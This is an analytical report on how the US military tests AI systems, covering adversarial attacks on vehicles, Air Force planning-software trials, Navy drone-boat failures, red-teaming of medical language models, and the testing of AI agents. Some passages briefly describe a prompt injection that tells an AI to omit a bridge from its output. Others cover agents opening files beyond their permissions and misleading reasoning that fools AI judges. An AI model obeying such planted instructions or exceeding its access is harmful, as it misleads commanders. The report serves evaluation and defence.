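This score can rise without each attack putting the vehicle in greater danger. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres per second to 6, so that *P* is 0.6. With equal weights, and *T* and *C* both at 0.9, *R* is 1.25. If the team learns to produce the same attack faster and more cheaply, lowering *T* and *C* to 0.55, *R* rises 41 per cent to 1.76, although the vehicle slows no further. Cheaper attacks matter in war because an enemy can use them more often, but anyone judging the vehicle would need to see the speeds as well as the score.

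DARPA awarded the contracts later than its 2025 announcement might suggest. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records $3.9 million for BAE Systems from 1 February 2026, and HigherGov (2026) lists the contract as running to 31 January 2028. A BidPulsar notice with the same title as SAM Daily's records $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, also from 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

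No SABER results appear to be public as of October 2026. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise, so if work began in February, the red team would have reached only the early experiments with the ground vehicle. Later results may not become public either, because SABER is classified at the Secret level and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A list of attacks that work would help an enemy, which is a reason for secrecy, but secrecy also means that the public dispute over laboratory attacks may continue after DARPA has the evidence to settle it.

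The programme does not build defences, so the red team will give its findings to the engineers whose systems it attacks and leave any repairs to them. In the FAQ, a bidder identified the ground vehicle as one from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road autonomy, and DARPA did not dispute this in its answer. In a trial at Fort Knox, four RACER vehicles searched a range for simulated enemies, with a person approving each shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the testers consider the vehicles ready for other jobs, such as carrying food and ammunition. The article does not mention any attempt to deceive the vehicles.

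## Whole-system trials of 2025: Air Force planning software and Navy drone boats

In 2025, the US Air Force and Navy both held trials without enemy interference and still ran into failures that testing a single model would probably have missed. Some of the Air Force's planning software chose weapons that did not suit the weather. Navy drone boats stopped without warning, one hit another, and one capsized the boat towing it.

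### Attack plans in eight seconds

The Air Force tests planning software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second experiment, DASH-2, was held in Las Vegas in July 2025 at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a unit that tests command tools. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software for "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The developers first watched crews do the task without help. At the end, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the software, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

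Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters the best-known figures. The crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed from these figures, which work out to one plan every 320 seconds for the crews and one every 0.8 seconds for the software.

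Other ways of counting give smaller ratios. The software delivered its set of plans 120 times faster than the crews did. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, Collins (2026) quotes Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, describing recommendations as "16-fold faster". Sixteen times eight seconds is only about two minutes, so he was probably timing something different. All these figures measure how quickly suggestions appeared on a screen, but a commander needs to know how soon a workable plan will be ready.

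Some of the machine-made plans would not have worked. In one example Claude gave, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. Such a weapon finds its target by heat, which thick cloud can hide. The choice might look correct in a test that supplied only lists of weapons and targets. The mistake appears when testers add weather data, which in a real headquarters would come from another part of the system. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's view that two weeks had not been long enough to build in the necessary checks, and that a person would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

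The official account is more favourable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", so the crews presumably made mistakes too. It also says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. But the experiment used only about 20 problems, and it is easy to find a change that would have fixed the failed plans after seeing which ones failed. The developers would have to test the changed algorithm on new problems to show that it was better in general.

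Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to those problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, but plans for the same target are not separate tests, because a tool that does not account for cloud may repeat that mistake in every plan for a cloudy target. Checking 6,000 solutions at 20 seconds each would take one person more than 33 hours. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a crew can look at just the top few, provided the ranking is sound.

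### The machines' better score in DASH-3

The software did much better in the next experiment, in September 2025. The tools had to write longer plans, such as how to move aircraft to a new base or protect a disabled ship, and British and Canadian personnel took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports for the Air Force that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

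Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training, under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the best tools retained in full but people forgot or misremembered under pressure.

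Some of these conditions are fair. Staff in a real war will be tired and hurried, and some of their problems will be new to them. The software had not seen the scenario before either. It is less clear how much of the software's advantage came from AI. If people failed mainly because they forgot the range of a missile, a searchable table might have closed part of the gap at much lower cost.

The 97 per cent figure is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent appears to describe people in general. Henley gives no score for the other tools. The winning company had reformatted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a headquarters, somebody would have to do that work whenever the data changed, and the published times don't appear to include it. A useful test of brittleness would be to give the same tool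 the original documents, with a few columns renamed, and see how far its score fell.

The DASH-3 simulation could not handle weather properly, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Weather had caused the mistake in Claude's DASH-2 example, so the high score in DASH-3 doesn't show whether the developers had corrected it. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs, but a tool can choose an unsuitable weapon without inventing anything.

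Even with these reservations, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss. At least one program probably did write better plans than the human participants when time was short, the problems were unfamiliar and the data was well prepared. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such plans is one of 13 steps in producing an order that forces can carry out.

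### Measuring people and software together

These percentages cover human plans and software plans separately. The Air Force intends crews to work with the software, but the official accounts give no comparable score for a crew that checked its suggestions and chose among them. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH-2, so the service may know more than it has published. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH-3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Scoring each plan as valid or invalid would miss that benefit, because a plan that needs a small repair may still save time.

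How well software scores on its own can be a poor guide to how well people and software perform together. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct, which may do worse in use than one that is 90 per cent reliable and easier to work with. They also point out that testers often overlook the opposite mistake, in which a person overrules a correct answer.

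| Per 1,000 decisions | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is correct | 950 | 900 |
| Tool's errors that operators correct | 10 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct answers that operators overrule | 19 | 18 |
| Team is correct | 941 | 962 |

Tool A might hide its reasoning, while Tool B lists the weather and fuel it assumed, so operators can spot a wrong assumption.

Testers would need about 1,600 independent decisions with each tool to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference by the usual statistical standard. Software can answer 1,600 questions overnight, but Helmer and colleagues say most trials can recruit tens of people at best.

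Giving each person more problems helps only a little, because one crew's decisions resemble each other. A careless crew will be careless on many problems. Statisticians estimate how many independent decisions a trial is worth with this formula:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *km* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of crews, *m* is the number of problems each crew solves, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 to 1. If 12 crews solve 20 problems each and ρ is 0.2, their 240 decisions give as much information as 50 independent ones. Adding ten crews would raise that to about 92, but giving the original 12 more problems could never raise it above 60. With 50 independent decisions, a score of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A trial of that size could detect a gap as wide as the one in DASH-3 but could not distinguish Tool A from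 Tool B.

Helmer and colleagues find that nobody has a validated way to simulate the operators, so testers cannot avoid the difficulty that way. Crews also remember problems they have solved, so if a crew solves a problem alone and then tries it again with the software, any improvement may come from memory. The usual remedy is to divide the problems into two sets. Half the crews solve set A alone and set B with the software, and the other half do the reverse. Testers also vary the order so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

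A fair comparison would have people alone, software alone and teams of both solve the same problems, which would be new to the developers, using the same information. The crews would have their normal reference material and enough training on the new tool to know its weaknesses. Officers would judge each plan without knowing where it came from. The organisers would time each attempt until someone had approved a plan that forces could carry out, and they would publish scores for every tool.

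Testers should also plant errors in some of the problems, just as they could have planted out-of-date records to measure over-trust in Maven. Planting an error such as the use of an infrared weapon on a cloudy day would show whether human review protects as well as Claude expects.

Testing with people traditionally comes late in development, as in the Pentagon's 2024 manual, and Helmer and colleagues warn that changes are difficult by then. The DASH experiments did better because operators worked beside the developers while the tools were still prototypes. In May 2026, the Air Force followed with a larger trial that combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way.

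### Drone boats that stopped, sped away and collided

The Navy's failures of 2025 involved small uncrewed boats, many of them Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs). BlackSea Technologies builds the GARC, and other companies supply the software that lets it navigate and follow orders by itself. These include Anduril, a defence start-up that makes the command software Lattice. A GARC can therefore fail because of the boat, the software, the connection between them or the people giving the orders.

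In May 2025, boats running Lattice did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives the number as "over a dozen". Anduril's reply, as described by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, mentions several boats that crews had to tow ashore because of a software fault. The reply appears to concern the same trial, and the two accounts may be compatible, since crews might have restarted some of the idle boats and towed the rest. "Over a dozen" is therefore the best available count of boats that stopped, though it is second-hand. Neither account gives the total number of boats in the trial, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

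The automatic stop was probably a safety feature that worked, since a boat that cannot act on its orders is usually safer drifting than continuing at 22 knots towards a pier. The fault was whatever kept the boats from following their instructions. Testers should count safety stops separately from failures to follow instructions, because a boat that stops whenever its software detects a possible problem may have an excellent safety record but never finish a mission.

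Testing one boat also gives little evidence of how reliable a fleet is, because boats that run the same software can all stop for the same reason. If 12 boats each had an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping, all 12 would stop together about once in a trillion trials. With shared software, that could be far more likely, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the stop could leave a whole group adrift.

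The next month, a GARC running software from a different company, L3Harris, capsized the boat that was towing it out to sea. Manson's book on Maven describes the incident in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone was supposed to stay in neutral with its autonomy off until it was well clear of the harbour. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock, and the autonomy came on. One of the software's rules was to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object.

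A towed boat can obey that rule only if the tow line is longer than 80 metres. The drone sped away, still attached, and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The drone then turned and came towards him, for reasons that are still unclear. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat picked up the man, who escaped serious injury.

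The 80-metre rule makes sense in open water, and the software would have scored well in a simulator test there. The failure occurred only because the rule, the tow line and the mistaken message combined. The software was operating in a situation its designers had not prepared it for, though no one has shown that the failure involved brittleness in a trained model. The towboat captain also had no way to take control of the drone, which a rehearsal in the harbour could have revealed.

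In July, one drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, which involved boats from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Whatever caused the stall, the collision shows that a stopped boat is safe only if other boats avoid it, which a trial with a single boat would not have tested.

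A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both the June and July incidents. The problems included poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software, the person said. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris without explaining why. L3Harris says that it stands behind its product's safety and that the operator who sent the mistaken message in June was not its employee.

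### Anduril's case for failing in tests

Anduril responded to the reports about its products by arguing that the purpose of testing is to find failures. "We do fail … a lot", the company wrote, adding that the published incidents were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs each year. In Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, its spokesperson called test failures "a natural – and intentional – part of that process". The company said engineers fixed the boats' software fault before testing resumed.

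The argument is partly right. A trial in which nothing fails may have been too easy, and it is much better to learn in a harbour than in battle that a drone does not follow commands. If companies lost their contracts over every reported failure, they would choose gentler tests. But a badly designed boat also fails tests, so the failures alone are not enough to tell whether a company is learning from them.

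The total number of tests does not settle the question either, because Anduril's thousands of tests may include many simple bench checks, which are a poor comparison for a trial with a dozen boats at sea. The company said its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one of them after falling 8,000 feet.

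Better evidence would be a record of each failure that names the cause, the change engineers made and the result of a retest under the same conditions, preferably run by someone outside the company. If a fault appears at random in one run out of ten, a single retest has a 90 per cent chance of going well even without a repair. Testers would need 29 clean runs in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fault now occurs in fewer than one run in ten. If they know exactly what triggers the fault, such as a particular message, they can repeat the trigger and learn much more from a single run.

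Anduril says that checks before an Altius trial found a launch tube recoiling dangerously, and that the drone flew successfully two days later, after a repair. One good flight is weak evidence that the repair worked, unless the fault would have recurred every time without it. In its reply about the idle boats, the company reports a repair but doesn't give the number of boats or runs in the retest.

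The public record of the June capsizing is better, although the software was not Anduril's. Investigators identified the mistaken message, and the boats were then given a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their operating mode. Rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. Testers could easily check the button by setting it and sending the boat the same message. But the changes would not stop a drone from trying to keep 80 metres from its towboat if someone switched on its autonomy another way.

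The timing of a failure also matters. Anduril sent about 40 of its early Ghost drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian jamming, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The company says it used the experience to design a better model, the Ghost X. Even if it did, Ukrainian soldiers suffered the consequences of the weakness, and a test with realistic jamming might have found it earlier.

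Finding a fault also does not guarantee that anyone will repair it. The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2025), found that the Navy office in charge of the Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, had not corrected problems found in developmental testing. The Navy had already received 20 of the 27 aircraft it planned to buy. The Triton is a conventional programme and Anduril did not build it, but the case shows why a buyer should ask for a list of uncorrected faults as well as the number of tests.

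The Navy has kept using drone boats. In July 2026 a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, during the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Earlier that month, US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike an Iranian naval base. The Navy evidently trusts the boats more than it did in 2025, but operators can also drive a GARC by hand, and Military Times does not say how much the boats did by themselves. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) describes a more direct trial of Lattice, in which a 368-ton ship off California practised emergency responses to system failures while the Navy and other observers watched. The companies ran that demonstration themselves on a different vessel, so it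 did not retest the boats that stopped.

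## Language models: the medical red-teaming pilot and the Mystic Depot harness

In the DASH experiments, officers could judge each plan as valid or invalid. Much of the work the Department of Defense gives language models, such as summarising intelligence reports, is harder to score, and the department's 2024 manual doesn't cover generative AI, so testers have tried other methods. In late 2024 CDAO ran a red-teaming exercise in military medicine, in which clinicians and analysts looked for faults in three language models. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked companies for Mystic Depot, a shared system for testing any AI model on government tasks.

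### Why tests for image classifiers fit poorly

A language model's answer may be partly right, unlike an image classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. If a summary has nine accurate sentences and one wrong grid reference, testers could score it 90 per cent or zero, and the better choice depends on whether anyone will use the grid reference to direct fire.

The same model also does many jobs. A staff officer might use it to translate a leaflet and then to draft a supply request, and a good translation score is weak evidence that it drafts supply requests well. Kane and Chaudhry contrast such models with the military's older AI systems, which each do one task and do not change.

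*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models are sensitive even to formatting that carries no meaning. A missing question mark can therefore change the test conditions, as fog does for a camera. Answers can also vary when nothing changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which repeated runs differed substantially under settings that users expected to give identical results. Testers who ask each question only once therefore cannot tell whether a bad answer reflects a weakness in the model or chance.

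Vendors also replace their models often. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and it wants new models in use within 30 days of release. If each vendor released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days. A test that took two months of clinicians' time would usually finish after a newer model had arrived.

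### The medical pilot

CDAO ran the medical exercise with the Pentagon's health affairs office and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, and announced the results on 2 January 2025. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

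The volunteer participants used fictional cases instead of real patients' data, and the organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that the findings included demographic bias but disclosed little else about them. CDAO had held a similar exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

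A clinician could look for demographic bias by describing the same chest pain to a model twice, changing only the patient's sex, and comparing the advice. This is a form of metamorphic testing. The clinician has to judge whether any difference is justified, because some symptoms call for different advice in men and women.

CDAO does not appear to have published its scoring method, so a finding could have been one bad answer, a type of bad answer or a participant's complaint. It is also unclear whether a second person checked each finding, or whether a wrong dose counted for more than clumsy wording.

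### Why 800 findings are not a failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, testers need the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, and CDAO does not seem to have released the former. Even if exactly 200 people produced exactly 800 findings, with no more than one finding per conversation, the failure rate would still depend on the total number of conversations.

| Conversations per person | Total conversations | Share with a finding |
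|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 4% |

Readers can't tell from the number of findings whether the models were nearly useless or fairly good. They also can't rank the models without knowing the number of attempts on each. If model A produced 400 findings in 4,000 conversations and model B produced 200 in 1,000, B would have failed twice as often despite having half as many findings.

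Some red-teaming studies do report a rate. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes a large exercise in which Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on medical questions. They judged 20.1 per cent of the responses inappropriate, and 51.3 per cent of those contained hallucinations, or about one response in ten overall. Indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially likely to produce hallucinations.

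Even such a rate is a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because red-teamers are trying to make it fail. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice on 30 per cent of leading questions and 1 per cent of plain ones. If half the red team's questions are leading, the chatbot will fail on 15.5 per cent of them. If only one patient in 50 asks a leading question, it will fail about 1.6 per cent of the time on the ward. Lohn's method of weighting each condition by how often it occurs would also work here, but it would require data on how patients and medics phrase their questions.

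The organisers' instructions can also change the result. Feffer and colleagues used an AI program to attack five language models 22,500 times, with the same attack method but 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm.

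The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because Feffer and colleagues did not vary these separately. They took both from five real sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. A nurse may also respond to instructions differently from an AI program. Even so, the medical pilot's participants had instructions too, and nobody who hasn't seen them can judge how much they affected the 800 findings.

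The exercise was probably more useful for discovering kinds of failure. CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for testing future products, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. If testers turn a finding into a fixed question with a scoring rule, they can put it to every new model and calculate a failure rate. A benchmark made up only of such questions would probably make newer models look better than they are, because it would test for the weaknesses of three models from 2024, and newer models may have different ones.

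### Hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates need similar care. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which they say leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The models also invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94 per cent of the time, though that worst result was not typical. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so the models it first tested are now at least 18 months old. Newer models may well do better, but the department does not appear to have published a rate for the ones it uses.

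Kane and Chaudhry do not name the models whose hallucination rates they quote or explain how the benchmark treats refusals to answer, which can change the rate a great deal. A model that declines 60 out of 100 questions and gets 11 of the other 40 wrong has hallucinated on 11 per cent of the questions, but on 27.5 per cent of those it answered. A model that answers all 100 and gets 27 wrong has almost the same error rate per answer, but gives users more than twice as many false answers.

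The HalluLens figures are weak evidence about how well Claude summarises documents in Maven, partly because the tasks differ. Short factual questions mostly test what a model retained from training, whereas a model summarising intelligence reports is given the facts. It may invent less, but it can make other mistakes, such as merging two reports about different bridges.

### What Mystic Depot is meant to do

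The Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released their request for Mystic Depot on 11 March 2026, with company responses due by 24 March. They wanted government benchmarks and an evaluation harness, which is software that runs different AI models through the same tests and scores them the same way. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness should take in new models automatically, run the tests, and score and report the results. It should also work on classified networks, including those with no outside connection.

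The benchmark requirements are more demanding. According to ExecutiveGov, companies must have a method for identifying the capabilities a mission needs, dividing these into measurable tasks, and writing realistic scenarios with clear scoring criteria. They must also set baselines with open models. One advantage of open models is that testers can keep a copy that never changes. If the copy's score jumps from one month to the next by more than its usual variation, something in the test has changed. A benchmark must also distinguish good models from mediocre ones, which it can't do once they all score 99 per cent.

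Vendors have an incentive to train their models on the test, so the benchmarks must resist gaming. Testers can withhold the questions, as the 2024 manual requires for an independent test set. This is difficult if the model runs on the vendor's servers, because each question passes through them. A harness on a closed government network would avoid that. Testers could also change the names and numbers in old questions. A model that scored 92 per cent on the originals and 75 per cent on equally hard new versions may have memorised the answers.

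Peck reports in Military Times that the request also aims to find out whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", a comparison missing from the published DASH results. Experts would use the harness to assess workload and usability as well as performance. The harness might test a new model alone overnight, but team trials also need people, and a trial with a dozen crews could take weeks, so commanders will probably get the results for the model first.

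The harness should simulate damaged or overloaded networks in a way that testers can repeat. A poor connection might mean that three of 12 reports never reach a language model. A good summary would mention the missing reports, because it would be dangerous to present the other nine as the full set.

The Mystic Depot harness must also support automated red teaming, including adversarial prompts. In a prompt injection attack, an enemy might leave behind a document containing a hidden instruction for any AI processing it to omit a certain bridge from its output. Software can try thousands of versions of that instruction, but it may miss attacks tailored to a particular defence, as standard attacks did with image models.

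Peck adds that the system must not favour particular vendors. This takes more than giving every model the same questions, because testers who refine their prompts on one company's model until it answers well may have found the wording that suits that model best.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends a similar approach, with a shared benchmark repository and testing throughout a model's life. It is unclear whether anyone has won a contract for Mystic Depot or built any of it. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), a company submits a short brief, then may pitch its idea and write a full proposal before it can receive a prototype contract.

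### A benchmark for summarising reports

A simple mission benchmark might test whether a model can summarise a night's intelligence reports for a brigade commander. Testers assemble 400 packets of 12 invented reports each. For each packet, two analysts agree on five facts the commander needs, such as the location of an enemy battalion and the loss of a bridge.

A summary passes if it states all five facts correctly, contains no false location, time or number, and is no longer than 150 words. The word limit prevents a model from including all five facts by copying out every report. A summary with only four of the facts fails, because the missing fact could be the one about the bridge.

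Testers also need a pass mark. Suppose experienced analysts with 20 minutes per packet write summaries that pass 85 per cent of the time. The testers might require the model to be clearly better, with its whole 95 per cent confidence interval above 85 per cent. A model that passes on 368 of the 400 packets scores 92 per cent, give or take 2.7 points, and meets the standard. One that passes on 352 scores 88 per cent, give or take 3.2 points, and narrowly misses it. This rule treats the analysts' score as exact, although it also has a margin of error.

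The testers then run the successful model on the same packets again, first with the original request and then with two reworded versions. The results here are invented.

| Request | Packets passed, of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 368 | 92% |
| Original wording, second run | 364 | 91% |
| A politer sentence with the same meaning | 360 | 90% |
| Staff abbreviations and two typing errors | 288 | 72% |
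| Passed in all four runs | 264 | 66% |

Suppose 24 packets changed between pass and fail across the two identical runs, and 26 changed between the original wording and the politer one. The figures are so close that politeness may have made no difference. If the abbreviations changed the result for 92 packets, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the model would be brittle to the kind of request a tired officer might type. Its average over the three wordings, about 85 per cent, would hide the problem.

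The bottom row is similar to robust accuracy for images, since a packet counts only if the model succeeds every time. This figure tends to fall as testers add runs, even for a model that is not brittle, so they should use the same number of runs for every model they compare. They should also check with analysts that each version means the same thing. A version with the words "key points only", for instance, might reasonably produce a summary with three facts.

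Scoring all 1,600 summaries by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 133 hours. Testers could use another language model as the judge, but that adds a second source of brittleness. Richard and colleagues describe a benchmark in which experts checked AI models that judged other AI systems' work, and none did well on every type of task. They also cite research that found a judge's verdicts can change when someone rewords the scoring rule without changing its meaning. Analysts should therefore score a random sample of the summaries by hand and check how often the judge agrees with their scores.

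### Agents that take actions

An AI agent can write an answer and also take actions such as searching a database or assigning a task. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether current test methods could justify confidence in such systems. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that agents weaken all of them.

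Many tests judge one output at a time, but an agent works through a chain of steps. If it gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from an error, it will complete the whole chain correctly about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95 per cent per step, the completion rate falls to 36 per cent. Real agents sometimes correct themselves, and one error can make the next more likely, so testers have to run the whole chain to find the true rate.

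Testers also have to score the agent's steps, because a good final answer can hide a bad step. An agent might write a sound plan after opening files it had no permission to read. An AI judge could check the record of each step, but the record can be misleading. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

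Testers of ordinary software save time by grouping inputs that the program should treat alike and trying one from each group. Richard and colleagues give an example of how this could fail with an agent that reassigns military units. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force is committed. Both are reassignments, so a tester might group them together, try only the first, and miss that the second would leave the main force exposed.

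Agents with a memory can change without a software update. In another scenario, an agent tracks ships for a naval task group and passes its picture from one watch to the next, including guesses that it doesn't label as such. Wiping the memory before each test would make the results easier to repeat, but the tested agent would no longer match the one at sea. Testers could instead save copies of the memory after one, four and 12 weeks and run the same scenarios with each copy.

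Agents that have each passed their own tests can also fail when they work together. One might plan fuel deliveries and another plan strikes, both sensibly, but with different assumptions about where a brigade will be. Testing the whole group is hard because results vary between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this normal variation. Testers would need to measure the variation first, then run enough different scenarios to detect a difference.

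Some of these difficulties also arise with human staffs. Richard and colleagues worry that two staffs using the same planning agent on the same problem could receive different options, but two staffs working without an agent would probably write different plans too. A fairer test would compare the spread of the agent's plans with the spread of human ones, and check whether the agent's worst plans are worse than the worst human plans. Richard and colleagues also inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of test methods and did not test any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

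They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions. Engineers can also add a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. For example, the program could block any order to move a screening unit until an officer approves it. Testers can check such a rule with ordinary software tests, but it won't stop a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

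Agents can also do damage during a test. Richard and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in evaluation programmes involving the models' cyber capabilities. Testers therefore need realistic copies of the databases and command systems an agent will use that give it no way to reach the real ones. DARPA is seeking a simulated marketplace where testers could observe how agents adapt, collaborate or deceive.

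Tests before fielding will not be enough for agents that keep changing, so Richard and colleagues propose that approval expire under conditions set in advance. A commander might be allowed to use an agent for 90 days, or until someone connects it to a new database. Testers would then have to examine it again.

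## The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks that the services test their systems properly, to cut its staff by about half and stop using contractors. Most of the office's work concerned conventional weapons, but one of the two directorates it closed had developed methods for testing AI. The Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee the testing of AI agents that need fresh approval, and therefore more testing, every 90 days.

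### Why Congress made the office independent

The M16 rifle was one of the scandals that led Congress to create the office in 1983. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* also cites the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests embarrassingly. The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armoured vehicle would survive enemy fire.

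The director must by law approve test plans and report the results for any programme with research and development costs above $525 million in 2020 dollars, or expected procurement costs above $3 billion, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025).

These thresholds suit ships and aircraft better than software. A planning tool that cost $100 million to develop would fall below both, so the office would oversee it only for another reason, such as strong interest in Congress or a critical role in combat.

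The director's independence protects the office's findings from the officials who buy weapons, but it did not stop the Secretary of Defense from cutting the office's staff.

### The order and its figures

Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader in a memorandum of 27 May 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He gave the office seven days to end all contractor support. After a 60-day "acclimation period", it could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. He also replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, a Navy test official.

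Press reports put the cut at between half and three-quarters, mostly because they counted different people. Military Times counted 94 staff, including 12 military personnel, so a fall to 46 was about half. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* compared 118 civilians with 30, a fall of 75 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that GAO found 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled.

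GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June 2026, lists authorised civilian posts by area. The totals here are the sums of its figures.

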